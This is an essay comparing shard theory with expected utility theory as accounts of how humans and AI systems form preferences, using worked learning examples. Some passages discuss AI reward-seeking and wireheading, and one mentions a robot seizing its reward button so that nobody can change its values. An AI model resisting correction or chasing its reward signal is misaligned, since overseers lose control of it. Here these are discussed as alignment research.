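# Shard theory and expected utility maximisation as accounts of human and AI preferences

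## What are the two accounts, and where do they disagree?

Shard theory and expected utility theory are two accounts of what it means for an agent, such as a person, an animal or a computer program, to prefer some things to others. Expected utility theory comes from economics and game theory, and describes an agent by one fixed function that scores every outcome. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022, is much newer. It describes an agent by many separate influences on its decisions, each acquired through learning and active only in some situations.

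In June 2023 Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Pope whether shard theory also covers highly organised behaviour. The influences in the published examples looked to Filan like little more than reflexes, yet building his laptop had taken a large number of people doing very specific jobs. He asked whether thought of that kind limited the relevance of shards and made expected utility the better account. Pope replied that most systems one could build from deep learning components are "still going to be in the shard theory domain". He said shards seemed like reflexes because he and his colleagues had chosen examples, such as drinking juice, where the behaviour is easy to see from outside and matches a simple reward. A state of mind can also activate a shard, he said, and the shard can influence the next thought. He imagined a shard that activates when someone is thinking rudely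 and steers their thinking away from rudeness, with no outward behaviour for anyone to reward.

### Shards and values

Deep learning is the training of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers instead of hand-written rules. In reinforcement learning, the system acts, receives a reward (a number, or in an animal something like the taste of sugar), and changes so that the computations that led to the reward are more likely to run again. Each time this happens is called a reinforcement event, and credit assignment is the part of learning that determines which computations a reward strengthens. A policy network takes in the agent's situation and outputs an action, or a probability for each possible action. A world model is the agent's learned representation of how things are and what would follow from its actions. A planner is whatever part of the agent uses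 the world model to construct possible courses of action and choose one.

A shard is a set of learned computations that influence decisions in contexts like those in which they were reinforced. "Context" covers everything that reaches the computation as input, including the agent's own current thoughts. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) developed the idea at length in *Shard Theory*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short notice from the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before the reward, such as deciding to meet the friend or telling a joke. After enough repetitions, the person has a "friendship-shard", which inclines them to spend time with the friend when the friend is nearby. The juice example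 works the same way, with a baby and a sweet taste. Pope and Turner use the word "bidding" for the way a shard raises or lowers the chance that the planner chooses a given plan. A shard need not do any planning itself, and they compare most shards to a thermostat or a bacterium.

Shard theory began as an account of people. Pope extends it to machines because he thinks that brains and current AI systems learn in much the same way. In his view, both get most of their knowledge by predicting their own input (sights and sounds for brains, text for AI systems), and reinforcement learning then steers the result. David Udell's overview, also called *Shard Theory*, presents it as a research program on how reward schedules relate to the values that a human or a program ends up with.

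Pope and Turner use "value" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech, where it means things like honesty or loyalty. They apply it to any contextual influence on a decision, so the pull of a biscuit on the table counts as a value, as does a commitment to telling the truth. Pope told Filan that values shape both which plans people think of and how they rank those plans. For example, people thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building think of firefighters, but not of an explosion that throws her body clear.

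Filan objected that people think of many things out of habit or because they are easy to think of, and that this has little to do with values in the sense that matters for AI alignment. Pope partly agreed. He thinks the influences people ordinarily call values differ from other influences mostly because other people endorse them and their owner does too on reflection. Someone who wants to be a good person wants to go on being one, whereas few programmers who are better at Python than JavaScript would refuse a pill that reversed this. So values in the moral sense are a subset of values in the shard sense, and Pope does not claim that a clear structural difference separates them from the rest.

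Shard theory also distinguishes reward from value. Pope calls reward the chisel that shapes a system's values. A person whose tastes grew out of sugar rewards need not want to maximise sugar or the reward signal itself. Similarly, Pope would not say that GPT-4's goal is to minimise the prediction error used to train it.

The definition of a shard is imprecise. When the theory was introduced, it had no procedure for listing the shards in a trained network and no exact rule for how competing bids combine into one action. For now, it is closer to a way of looking at agents than to a quantitative model.

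### Expected utility

Expected utility theory, by contrast, has had its numbers since the 1940s. A utility function U is a fixed assignment of numbers to outcomes, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The expected utility of an action a is the average of those numbers, with each outcome o weighted by its probability given the action:

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) × U(o)

An expected utility maximiser takes the action for which this sum is largest. Suppose a baker is deciding whether to bake an extra batch of bread. A batch that sells is worth 10 to her, a batch that goes stale is worth −5, and not baking is worth 4 for certain. With a 70 per cent chance of a sale, baking has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5, so she bakes. If the chance falls to 50 per cent and her utilities stay the same, the expected utility of baking is 2.5, so she doesn't bake. The two options tie at 60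 per cent.

One may ask where such numbers could come from, since nobody carries a table of them around. John von Neumann and Morgenstern answered by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. They considered an agent choosing between lotteries, a lottery being a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
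- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when someone mixes each of them, in the same proportion, with a third lottery C.

They proved that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. Conversely, any agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility meets the four conditions.

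That is a strong result about preferences, but it doesn't describe the mechanism that produces them. An agent can satisfy the axioms without any part of it storing utilities or calculating expected utility. The theorem also gives no reason to think that a particular agent satisfies them. The usual reason given is that an agent who breaks the axioms is open to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with less than it started with. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines this argument for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least human cognitive ability.

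### Where context comes in

Both accounts allow that people behave differently in different situations, as the baker did. For an expected utility maximiser, the situation can change only which actions are available and how likely each outcome is, not how much each outcome is worth. On the shard account, the situation also determines which preferences are active.

On AXRP, Pope gave the example of a dieter who hides the Oreos. If eating Oreos and being fit each had a fixed utility, the dieter would strike the best balance between them and leave the packet where it was, because hiding it would only throw away information. Hiding it makes sense if seeing the packet activates an otherwise dormant shard. The shards active during calm, abstract thought favour a future without Oreos, so they steer the dieter away from the sight that would activate the opposing shard.

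An expected utility theorist can reply that resisting a visible biscuit is unpleasant, so the outcome "fit, after an evening of temptation" is worth less than "fit, after a quiet evening". An ordinary maximiser would therefore hide the packet to get the better outcome. I think most theorists would accept that this reply works, but it requires expanding the list of outcomes to include the dieter's state of mind.

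If the list can grow without limit, any behaviour will fit some utility function, so it matters what calling an agent a "maximiser" is supposed to mean.

### What "is an expected utility maximiser" can mean

The weakest claim is that one can describe the agent's choices as maximising expected utility, whatever happens inside it. Call such an agent an as-if maximiser. Pope thinks this description is too easy to satisfy, and repeats the classic objection that a brick, in the same sense, maximises its compliance with the laws of physics. He adds that machine learning researchers sometimes analyse a neural network by replacing it with an optimiser that minimises an explicit "energy function" and produces exactly the same outputs. This function is mathematically very close to a utility function, but someone who studied it would learn no more about the network's preferences than from the network's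 raw numbers. Pope concedes the obvious reply that a proper utility function ranges over states of the world and an energy function does not. With that restriction, the as-if claim does have content, because a fixed ranking of, say, loaves and money rules out some patterns of choice. How much content it has depends on how finely one may divide the outcomes, as with the Oreos.

A different claim is that the agent comes close to maximising within some domain. Chess programs are the standard example. The LessWrong post *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will …* points out that they are extremely superhuman at chess without having preferences over all possible states of the world. Calling a chess program a maximiser in this sense lets us predict a good deal about its next move but nothing about how it would act outside chess.

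The most demanding claim is that an agent is an explicit maximiser, meaning that it internally represents a utility function and searches for the option that scores highest on it. Shard theorists reject this as a description of what deep learning usually produces. Pope contrasts shards with a network that has learned to classify outcomes as better or worse. Shards are less consistent than such a network, they switch on and off, and they influence the agent's current thoughts instead of grading complete outcomes.

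Shard theorists can accept near-maximisation within a domain, since a collection of shards could play excellent chess. They also allow that the as-if claim may be true, but doubt that knowing the utility function would be very informative. Filan asked why, if simple influences can combine in complicated ways, they could not combine into an agent that never loses a gold coin in expectation. Pope answered that even if one could extract a utility function from a human brain, and even if the work were worth doing, the function would be enormously complicated. It would certainly not be "maximise money", because nobody wants the whole planet turned into money.

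### Who holds what

Pope thinks the shard description still applies as systems become more capable, because shards can influence thoughts as well as movements. He once expected shards to make every beneficial bargain with one another, which would have made the whole agent close to a maximiser. He gave up that idea largely because it seemed to require too much computation, and now compares human values to a negotiated coalition.

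Turner, his co-founder, disagrees with him here. Turner expects a wide range of shard agents to settle into maximising expected utility, given time and the ability to modify themselves, but he regards the utility function as a measure the agent makes for its own use. He thinks an agent would not knowingly adopt a utility function whose results it already finds absurd. In a note added to *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a 2022 post, he wrote that it is "extremely hard and anti-natural" to get an agent that settles on optimising a single quantity such as diamonds.

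Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for his work on decision theory, thinks the best guess is that advanced AI will eventually be an explicit maximiser with a utility function that represents all the shards' values. The post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* goes further, offering as a theorem that agents maximise expected utility if they choose actions for their consequences and, on examining how they decide, would not choose to change it.

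Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, complains that shard theory, taken literally, restates what many machine-learning researchers already assume, that a network is a set of heuristics. He also complains that its advocates are so keen to rebut the expected utility picture that they neglect the question he finds most interesting, which is how agents with goals emerge from collections of shards. Turner has written about that question and denies ignoring it, but he agrees that there is a substantial gap.

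## What does the example of the baby and the juice establish?

The juice story is Pope and Turner's most detailed attempt to show how something like a goal could develop from reflexes. They published it in September 2022, in the sixth of twelve posts in their *Shard Theory* sequence. It is a thought experiment, and they call it speculative.

### From sugar to the juice-shard

The example assumes three things about the brain. First, most of the cortex, the part that does the learning and deciding, starts out close to random, so a newborn has no built-in idea of juice. Second, the brain learns to predict its sensory input. Third, the genes specify simple circuits that produce a reward when something like sugar touches the tongue. Pope accepted these assumptions with some qualifications when Filan (2023) put them to him. He thinks the genes also supply a few behaviours directly, such as keeping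 the heart beating, pulling a hand away from pain and looking at faces more than at other things.

At first the baby waves her arms, and by luck some juice gets into her mouth. The sugar triggers a reward, and credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to it. After some repetitions she has a reflex to reach for juice when it is in view. A patch of the right colour in the middle of her visual field is enough to trigger the reflex, so she doesn't need any idea of what juice is.

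Meanwhile, the baby is developing a rough world model by learning to predict what she will see and feel. Suppose this model places some juice behind her, out of sight. She happens to turn round and sees the juice, which triggers her old reflex to drink it. Because turning round also preceded the reward, credit assignment strengthens turning round in situations where her world model places juice behind her. This new behaviour is triggered by where her model places the juice, rather than by what she can see, and the later steps in the example depend on that change.

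The baby next begins to plan. Predictive learning has already taught her roughly what her movements do. A rule such as "if this movement would bring the juice into view, make it" uses that knowledge and tends to lead to sugar, so it also grows stronger. Pope and Turner suppose that such rules develop into a crude planner, which can string several steps together. By then the original reflexes have become a juice-shard, which bids for plans that the world model predicts will end with juice.

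Other shards form at the same time, perhaps around friendly adults or toys. A baby who kept turning back and forth between the juice and her father would reach neither, so learning also favours settling on one plan.

### Why the adult refuses the wire

The baby grows into an adult who still likes juice and knows something about brains. A surgeon offers her a wire that will stimulate her sugar-reward circuit directly, a procedure called wireheading. Pope and Turner think her juice-shard would bid against the wire, because the shard bids for juice and her world model correctly predicts that people with such a wire drink less of it. If childhood had taught her to want reward, she should accept, since the wire delivers far more reward than juice could. But on their account, nothing strengthened the thought "this will set off my sugar circuit", because it played no part in her early decisions.

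Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes the same argument about machines. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses reward without the task (for example, the reward from pizza without the pizza) over the task without reward. He then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot comes to understand exactly what the button does, and can predict that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. Past training has strengthened computations about rubbish, so Turner sees no reason for the robot to want this. Pope adds that the robot might seize the button anyway, to stop anyone from changing its values, but he counts that as seeking power rather than reward.

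This may seem to contradict the textbooks, which commonly define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. Some theorems also guarantee that certain algorithms will learn the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner answers that these theorems require the agent to explore far more than any real agent could. If they applied to people, the high reward from cocaine on the other side of the world would work its way back through every intermediate step until everyone set off to find it. In practice, someone who has never taken cocaine has had no reward from it to learn from, and a robot that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself.

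In academic slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes the underlying difficulty as two demands on any theory that uses reward to explain natural agents. Reward has to be simple enough to be an innate signal, and it is also supposed to be what the agent tries to achieve. It is hard to find anything in a person that meets both demands. In the juice example, the sugar circuit meets the first, and juice, as the world model represents it, meets the second.

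The example shows a possible way for a simple reward to lead an agent to care about an object in the world instead of the reward. This matters because many people had assumed that a system trained on reward must end up wanting reward. But the example does not favour shards over utility functions. An expected utility maximiser whose utility depended on how much juice it drank would also turn down the wire, for the same reason.

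The route is also only one of several. Turner points out that a person who eats pizza while thinking "this is going to be so rewarding" may have that thought strengthened, and so come to care more about reward. In a footnote, he says he thinks most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were really hungry. This fits poorly with a theory in which they learned to want the pizza. Turner says he doesn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, so the footnote doesn't refute him, but it suggests that people are closer to wanting reward than the story of the wire implies.

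### The same learning in numbers

Pope and Turner give no equations for the baby. The example below is invented for illustration, with the simplest learning rule that fits the story. Let the baby's tendency to reach for visible juice have a strength s, which starts at 0. The logistic function turns the strength into a chance of reaching:

P(reach) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Each time the baby reaches and gets juice, s rises by 1 minus the probability that she would reach. If she doesn't reach, she gets no reward and s doesn't change. REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms for training a policy network, would apply the same rule with a reward of 1 and a step size of 1. Turner has since specified that his essay is about this family of algorithms.

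| Rewarded reaches so far | Strength s | Chance of reaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.76 |

The gains shrink as the habit forms, because a reach that was already likely teaches her less.

A response that the baby never tries gains no strength, however large its reward would have been. If she could also touch an exposed wire, and that response had its own strength of −7, her chance of touching the wire on any occasion would be about 1 in 1,100, and she might well go through childhood without doing so. But if the wire's reward were 10 and she touched it once by accident, REINFORCE would multiply the increase in strength by the reward. The strength would jump to about 3, and her chance of touching the wire again would rise to 95 per cent.

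So the adult's refusal of the wire depends on what happened to her before she could think about wires. Turner accepts this, and says that if an AI might hit its reward button while exploring early in training, developers should keep the button away from it until it can foresee the effects, just as one keeps cocaine away from a baby. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post from the AI safety group Geodesic, describes the same "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which what a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it explores first.

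An economist could interpret the same table without mentioning shards. Economists often assume that people choose with some noise, picking the option with higher utility more often when the difference in utility is larger. In the most common version, the logit model, the chance of choosing to reach is the same logistic function of s, where s is now the utility of reaching minus the utility of not reaching, so the predictions are identical.

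A utility function is supposed to stay fixed, but the economist can still explain why s keeps rising, because the baby's beliefs may change. Suppose juice always has a utility of 2 for the baby and the effort of reaching always has a utility of -0.5. Then s equals 2 times her confidence that reaching will get her the juice, minus 0.5. If her confidence goes from 0.25 to 0.50, then 0.69, then 0.84, this fixed utility function reproduces every row of the table. On this reading, the baby liked juice all along and has been learning how to get it.

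The two readings predict different behaviour only when the context changes and the outcome does not. Suppose that all three rewarded reaches happened in the kitchen, and that half of the strength they built up depends on seeing the kitchen. In the garden, with the same juice at the same distance, the strength is 0.59 and the chance of reaching falls to 64 per cent. A baby with a fixed utility function and the same confidence as before would still reach 76 per cent of the time.

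Even then, someone who saw only the lower figure could attribute it to doubt about whether reaching works outdoors, since a confidence of 0.54 that it does would produce exactly that figure. Watching a baby become keener on juice therefore cannot settle whether she has a shard or a utility function. A test has to measure the subject's beliefs or hold them constant, which is easier with monkeys choosing between juices in a laboratory than with a baby in a thought experiment.

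### What the story leaves out

Juice brings a simple reward within seconds of a visible movement. Few of the things people call values are like that, and abstract thought is even less so. The account of how the planner forms is also less well supported than the account of the earlier stages. Pope and Turner give a reason why pieces of planning would lead to reward, but they assume that the pieces combine into something that can compare whole courses of action.

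The post sets aside moral philosophy, imitation and learned reinforcers, which are large omissions for a theory of human values. A child who watches her brother open a new kind of carton can copy him at once, before reward has reinforced any attempt of her own. An adult can give up meat after reading a philosophical argument, without any obvious reward for doing so.

A learned reinforcer is something that has come to act as a reward because it used to predict one. Pope's example to Filan was a dog whose trainer makes a sound before each treat. Eventually the sound itself becomes rewarding, and the trainer can use it to train the dog further. If babies learn this way, the sight of the carton or the noise of the fridge can soon strengthen behaviour without any sugar. This helps shard theory explain values that are remote from any innate reward. It also makes the theory harder to test, because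 almost anything in a person's past might have become a reinforcer.

Filan also asked about identical twins, who tend to share many preferences even when they grow up apart. This is surprising if values come from experience. Pope said that he was not defending a blank slate, and that his first guess for any trait is about half genes and half environment. He thinks genes mostly work by shaping the reward circuits. A child whose circuits respond more strongly to sugar will get more reinforcement from ice cream and come to like it more, though no gene specifies a liking for ice cream. Filan suggested religious observance as a harder case, but admitted that he hadn't checked the twin results for it. Pope guessed that genes might affect how rewarding people find the feeling of awe. This is possible, but a response to awe is much less simple than a response to sugar.

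Pope himself raised the most difficult case for the simple explanation. Experimenters sprayed very salty water into rats' mouths, which the rats hated, and they learned to avoid the sprayer. The experimenters then injected the rats with a compound that imitates the effects of severe salt deprivation. The rats went straight to the sprayer and tried to get salt water out of it. All their experiences with the sprayer had been bad, so the learning rule used above for the juice predicts that they would have stayed away.

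Pope's explanation, shared by the researcher Steven Byrnes, is that the genes build in a predictor for the taste of salt. As the rat learns about its surroundings, this predictor becomes linked to the part of its world model that represents the sprayer. When the rat runs short of salt, an innate routine makes anything linked to the predictor attractive. Filan objected that this no longer sounded like reward strengthening whatever came before it, because the rat must have stored which things were salty and then reversed its attitude to them. Pope thinks the difference is small, because the brain is now selecting behaviour that scores well on its salt detector instead of on reward in general.

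Filan seems to have the stronger argument. A shard is supposed to influence decisions in contexts like those in which it was reinforced, but the rats had never been rewarded for approaching the sprayer in any context. An expected utility theorist can more easily explain why they approached it, because they knew where the salt was, and salt is worth more to an animal that lacks it. As with the hidden Oreos, this explanation requires the outcome to include the animal's state, but few people would object to including a shortage of salt.

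### Would broad training teach an agent to want reward?

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher broadly sympathetic to shard theory, objected to the claim that trained agents won't aim at reward. He argued that reinforcement learning selects for systems that get more reward in training. If the only task is to fetch juice, wanting juice and wanting reward lead to the same behaviour, so training favours neither. But companies are training AI systems on more kinds of task, and wanting juice doesn't help an agent solve a maze or write a sonnet. As the tasks multiply, fewer things correlate with reward in all of them, and an agent that pursues an imperfect proxy will get less reward than one that pursues reward itself. Chan agrees that agents don't always aim at reward, but considers it a good first approximation to say that they do.

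Turner had already partly answered this. He wrote that evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly care about other things, so selecting for something does not guarantee agents that want it. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for whatever reliably produces it. For example, an agent that simply likes solving mazes and writing sonnets scores as well as one that does both for the reward.

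In his reply to Chan, Turner added an analogy with a gunsmith who understands natural selection but knows no biology. The gunsmith predicts that wolves will evolve rifles because wolves with rifles would leave more offspring, but he doesn't consider whether any series of mutations leads to rifles. Similarly, Turner says, reward can strengthen a desire for reward only if that desire already influences the agent's decisions. In the discussion, he gave a chance of around 2 to 5 per cent that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about 60 per cent that they care about it to some extent.

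The reply is weaker than it looks. Suppose that the strength of the baby's reaching is a sum of contributions from different features, each with its own weight. After a rewarded reach, REINFORCE raises the weight of every feature that was present, even those whose weight was zero and so had no influence on what she did. If "juice in view" and "sugar reward on its way" are both active in her brain, both weights rise by the same amount. Turner noticed a version of this problem and corrected his essay in November 2022. The essay had originally described reward as strengthening the computations that came before it, which is not true in general for this family of algorithms.

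So even an idle thought of reward can gain influence, and the argument holds only if the thought is absent. That is a safe assumption for a baby, who has no concept of her own reward circuits. Once the thought is present, Chan's point about many tasks applies. The weight on "juice in view" rises only when the task involves juice, while the weight on "reward on its way" rises in every task. Turner concedes that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts of reward in this way, but maintains that they are only one of the motives that could produce the rewarded behaviour.

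Unlike the baby, language models are trained on a great deal of text about reinforcement learning before anyone applies it to them, so they already have the concept of reward when it begins. Turner has since accepted that he overlooked this in 2022, and he now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did then. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that cares mainly about its reward signal.

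*Physics of RL*, a post from March 2026, turns Chan's objection into a mathematical model. On each attempt at a task, the AI either reasons about how to get reward or works on the task directly. The approach that gets more reward becomes more common, and the AI gets better at each approach with use. What it learns on one task carries over in part to similar tasks. In simulations, reward-seeking became more likely to win as the variety of tasks increased. If reward-seeking started out rarer, a larger variety of tasks could make up for that. The number of tasks required followed a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplied that number by roughly the same factor.

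This result assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and that it transfers between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. The first assumption fails if knowing how to solve mazes is more useful in a maze than thinking about the grader. The post calls several of its other simplifications unrealistic, including the sharp division between attempts that involve reward-seeking and attempts that don't. It proposes testing the model on language models set up for the purpose, in which experimenters could measure how much reward-seeking helps on each task and how well it transfers.

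## Can shards account for planning, principles and reflection?

People don't get sugar for making a careful plan or thinking a polite thought, so the juice example alone cannot explain why they do either. Pope answers that a shard can respond to one thought by steering the next, but this answer needs an explanation of how such a shard could form.

### Shards that act on thoughts

In his 2022 summary of the theory, Chan gives the example of a child who remembers drinking juice and then settles on a plan that gets her some. The reward strengthens whatever brought up the memory, so her juice-shard becomes more likely to bring it up when doing so would help. The shard now influences what she pays attention to as well as how she moves. If no such memory had ever come before a reward, the shard would have no particular tendency to bring one up.

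Pope's example of a shard that steers people away from rude thoughts is harder to explain, because thinking less rudely brings no direct reward. On AXRP, he relied on Byrnes's idea of "RL (reinforcement learning) on thoughts". In a series of posts on brain-like AI, Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns almost everything it does and a small, mostly innate part that steers it. The learning part produces a thought, such as a plan, a memory or an idea. Learned predictors, which he calls thought assessors, then estimate what the thought implies for things the innate part responds to, such as food or pain. The innate part combines these estimates to judge how promising the thought is. Promising thoughts persist and become more likely in future, while other thoughts replace the unpromising ones.

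Byrnes thinks, for example, that the grimace of disgust and the feelings that go with it are innate, while the concept of disgust is learned and differs between cultures. The triggers are also largely learned. If a man announces that he is about to lick his armpit, the thought alone may disgust people nearby, although they have tasted and smelled nothing.

A standard equation from reinforcement learning shows how a thought could earn a reward of its own:

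δ = r + V(next) − V(now)

V is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward is still to come, r is any reward that arrives at this moment, and δ is the signal that drives learning. When δ is positive, learning strengthens the step the agent just took. For example, a woman is about to send a colleague a rude reply. She expects a quarrel, so V is −2. Then she thinks of asking him what he meant, and V rises to 3. No reward has arrived, so δ = 0 + 3 − (−2) = 5. Her brain strengthens the step from the rude thought to the civil one before she has typed anything. After enough repetitions, she has something like Pope's shard.

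Her estimates come from experience, including past quarrels. If civil replies turn out no better than rude ones, the estimate for the civil thought will fall and the habit will weaken. Internal rewards can therefore shape thinking between external rewards, but in this simple version they still depend on the external ones.

Reinforcement learning on thoughts can explain self-deception as easily as self-control, because the same rule also strengthens unprincipled habits of thought. If the woman thinks "he deserves it" instead, and this raises V from −2 to 0, then δ is 2 and her brain strengthens the excuse. An older account on LessWrong, which also divides the mind into parts, describes a similar case in which someone whose anger has often led to harm learns to become confused whenever anger would otherwise arise. A learned rule is enough to explain this, even though it looks as if some part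 of the person wants to block the anger.

### Filan's veganism

Pope thinks choosing food and reflecting philosophically activate different populations of shards. The shards active when people choose from a table of food are quick and closely tied to the senses, while those active when people ask whether a way of thinking will make them who they want to be are slower and more introspective. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone choosing an apple would ask whether they wanted to be the sort of person who likes apples.

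Filan replied that he is a vegan. He has nothing against the taste of meat, but when he sees it on a menu he rules it out on principle. Pope said this was unusual but possible, and suggested that people learn a preference for symmetry in their beliefs. Someone who cares about human suffering, and who can find no relevant difference between humans and animals, will feel some pressure to care about animal suffering too. The pressure can extend even to fish, which look nothing like us.

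Pope didn't spell out the steps, but they could go as follows. Other people object when a child is inconsistent, and she feels relief when she gives a consistent answer. She then learns to look for a way to remove an inconsistency whenever she notices one. Years later she reads about farming, notices that she treats pigs and dogs differently, and concludes that she shouldn't eat pigs. A reflex tied to particular dishes couldn't explain how this conclusion changes what she eats, because vegans also refuse dishes they have never seen. But shards can attach to concepts in the world model, which is how the baby came to turn towards juice that was out of sight. A shard attached to the concept "made from animals" would activate for an unfamiliar stew as soon as she learned what was in it.

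This explanation is coherent, but it doesn't predict much. Most people dislike being caught in an inconsistency, yet most eat meat. Pope says the outcome depends on how a person thinks about who counts morally and on which symmetries seem appropriate to them, but those factors would explain veganism and meat-eating equally well.

The June 2024 post *shard theory is it true for humans* compares the theory with research in psychology and neuroscience. It grants that shard theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning, but objects that the theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make the learning of values less dependent on particular situations. Veganism seems to be an example, since an argument about animals can change someone's attitude to hundreds of foods in an afternoon, without any reward or punishment for eating them.

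Pope could reply that the argument changes the diner's world model, and that her existing shards respond to the change. This may well be right, but it explains the case mostly by a change of belief, as an expected utility theorist would. The theorist would say that the diner always gave a low utility to causing suffering, and has now learned that her lunch causes it.

The two accounts predict different behaviour when a vegan knows something relevant but isn't thinking about it. Some winemakers clarify their wine with a substance made from fish bladders. A vegan who knows this, and whose utility function gives a low value to using animal products, will check the bottle if checking is easy. If she avoids animal products because of a shard, she will check only when something reminds her of animals, which a wine list rarely does. A psychologist could test this by making sure that a group of vegans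 all know about the wine, then reminding some of them about animals before they order. An expected utility theorist could still say that remembering takes effort, but would then have to specify how much effort it takes.

### Reflection on one's own values

Pope told Filan that he had also informally tested whether trained networks can reason about their own preferences, using OpenAI's models from text-davinci-001 to GPT-4. In one test, he described a button that would make the model hate humans, then argued that if the model hated humans, pushing the button would be a good idea, so the model should push it. The earliest model agreed. Text-davinci-003 refused but gave a poor reason. GPT-4's answer identified the mistake, which was to confuse the model's current preferences with those it would have later.

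In another test, the model had to decide whether to perform experimental brain surgery on someone. It first simulated the patient after the operation, and the simulated patient said he would never have agreed to it but was now delighted. The early models recommended going ahead, but GPT-4 treated the sudden change in the patient's preferences as a warning.

Pope doubts that OpenAI trained the models on questions like these. But LessWrong writers had for years discussed pills that change a person's values, so GPT-4 may have learned the usual answer from them. A sensible answer about an imaginary button doesn't show that a system would protect its values in practice. The tests do suggest that prediction followed by reinforcement learning can produce competent reasoning about preferences, without anyone writing a utility function into the system.

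Pope goes further and argues that training could easily produce a lasting wish to be good. Neural networks tend to learn low-frequency functions, whose output changes little as the input changes. What counts as good depends on the details of each case, but the wish to go on being good hardly varies between cases. He adds that people usually find it easier to want to be good in future than to behave well now.

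If Pope is right, such a wish could hold a collection of shards together. It would also bring his account closer to the one he rejects, because a preference that stays the same in almost every context is not very contextual. But the wish would still fall well short of a utility function, since it wouldn't determine, for example, how much honesty to give up for kindness.

### A classifier that steers a language model

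Pope offered Filan an analogy from language models to argue that learned assessors of thoughts are possible. A sentiment classifier is a program that classifies text as positive or negative. One can attach such a classifier to a language model's hidden states, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If one then adjusts the hidden states so that the classifier scores them as more positive, the model starts to write more positively.

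Pope didn't name the paper he was thinking of. The method he described closely resembles one that Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues developed for GPT-2, an early language model, in *Plug and Play Language Models* (2019). But he recalled that the classifier had learned from only 200 positive and negative examples, which better fits *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs* (2022), whose sentiment classifiers learned from 200 Yelp and Amazon reviews of each kind. He may have had the later paper in mind, or have combined the two.

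Dathathri and colleagues left GPT-2's 345 million parameters unchanged and added a classifier with about a thousand. As the model generates each word, the classifier estimates from the hidden states how likely the text is to be positive. The program makes a small change to those states to raise the estimate, and repeats this three to ten times. GPT-2 then chooses its next word from the altered states. When the text began with "The potato", positive steering produced a family's beloved recipe for potato chips, and negative steering produced a warning that potatoes can make you fat and even kill you.

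The method combines two probabilities:

p(x | a) ∝ p(x) × p(a | x)

Here x is a text and a is the desired attribute, in this case being positive. The first factor is the probability that the language model writes the text, and the second is the probability the classifier assigns to the text being positive. The table uses invented numbers and assumes only three possible texts.

| Text | Language model, p(x) | Classifier, p(a \| x) | Product | Share after steering |
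|---|---|---|---|---|
| The potato is a root vegetable. | 0.600 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 45% |
| The potato salad was lovely. | 0.399 | 0.90 | 0.359 | 54% |
| Potato lovely lovely joy superb. | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.15% |

The classifier alone would choose the third text, which is nonsense. Dathathri and colleagues report this problem with their method, which without a check soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They prevent it by pulling the altered model back towards the original.

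This is why Pope denies that the classifier's score is a utility. If it were, the best of all possible texts would be the one with the highest score, which would probably be gibberish that the classifier scored wrongly. The score is useful only for nudging a model that already writes sensible English. He thinks the same is true of the assessors in a person's brain. People don't want surgery that would convince them that everything is fine, although their assessors would presumably give it a very high score.

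Byrnes thinks the brain grades its plans, but that people's plans need not aim at high grades. They would do so only if a person's world model included the grader and the winning plans were plans for getting high marks from it. Similarly, the chess program AlphaZero evaluates positions with a learned network while it plays, but it searches for a way to win the game, not a way to deceive the network.

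An economist could accept all of this and still find a utility function for the system as a whole. The shares in the last column match the logit model of noisy choice if each text has a utility of ln p(x) + ln p(a | x). The potato salad then has a utility of −0.92 − 0.11 = −1.03 and the nonsense −6.91 − 0.01 = −6.92, so the nonsense no longer has the higher utility. But almost all of the difference comes from the first term, which measures only how likely GPT-2 already was to write each text. This function mixes the system's habits with its preferences, so it supports Pope's view that one can often find a utility function without learning much from it.

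The analogy shows that a small learned judge can redirect a much larger system from within. Several judges can also work at once, much like several shards bidding together. Dathathri and colleagues, for example, combined topics with sentiments, each with its own adjustable strength. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) lists several later ways of steering a language model without changing its parameters, including some that act directly on its internal representations. In every case, though, engineers built the steering mechanism and attached it to the model, whereas a shard and its connections to everything it influences have to arise through learning.

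### From reflexes to planners

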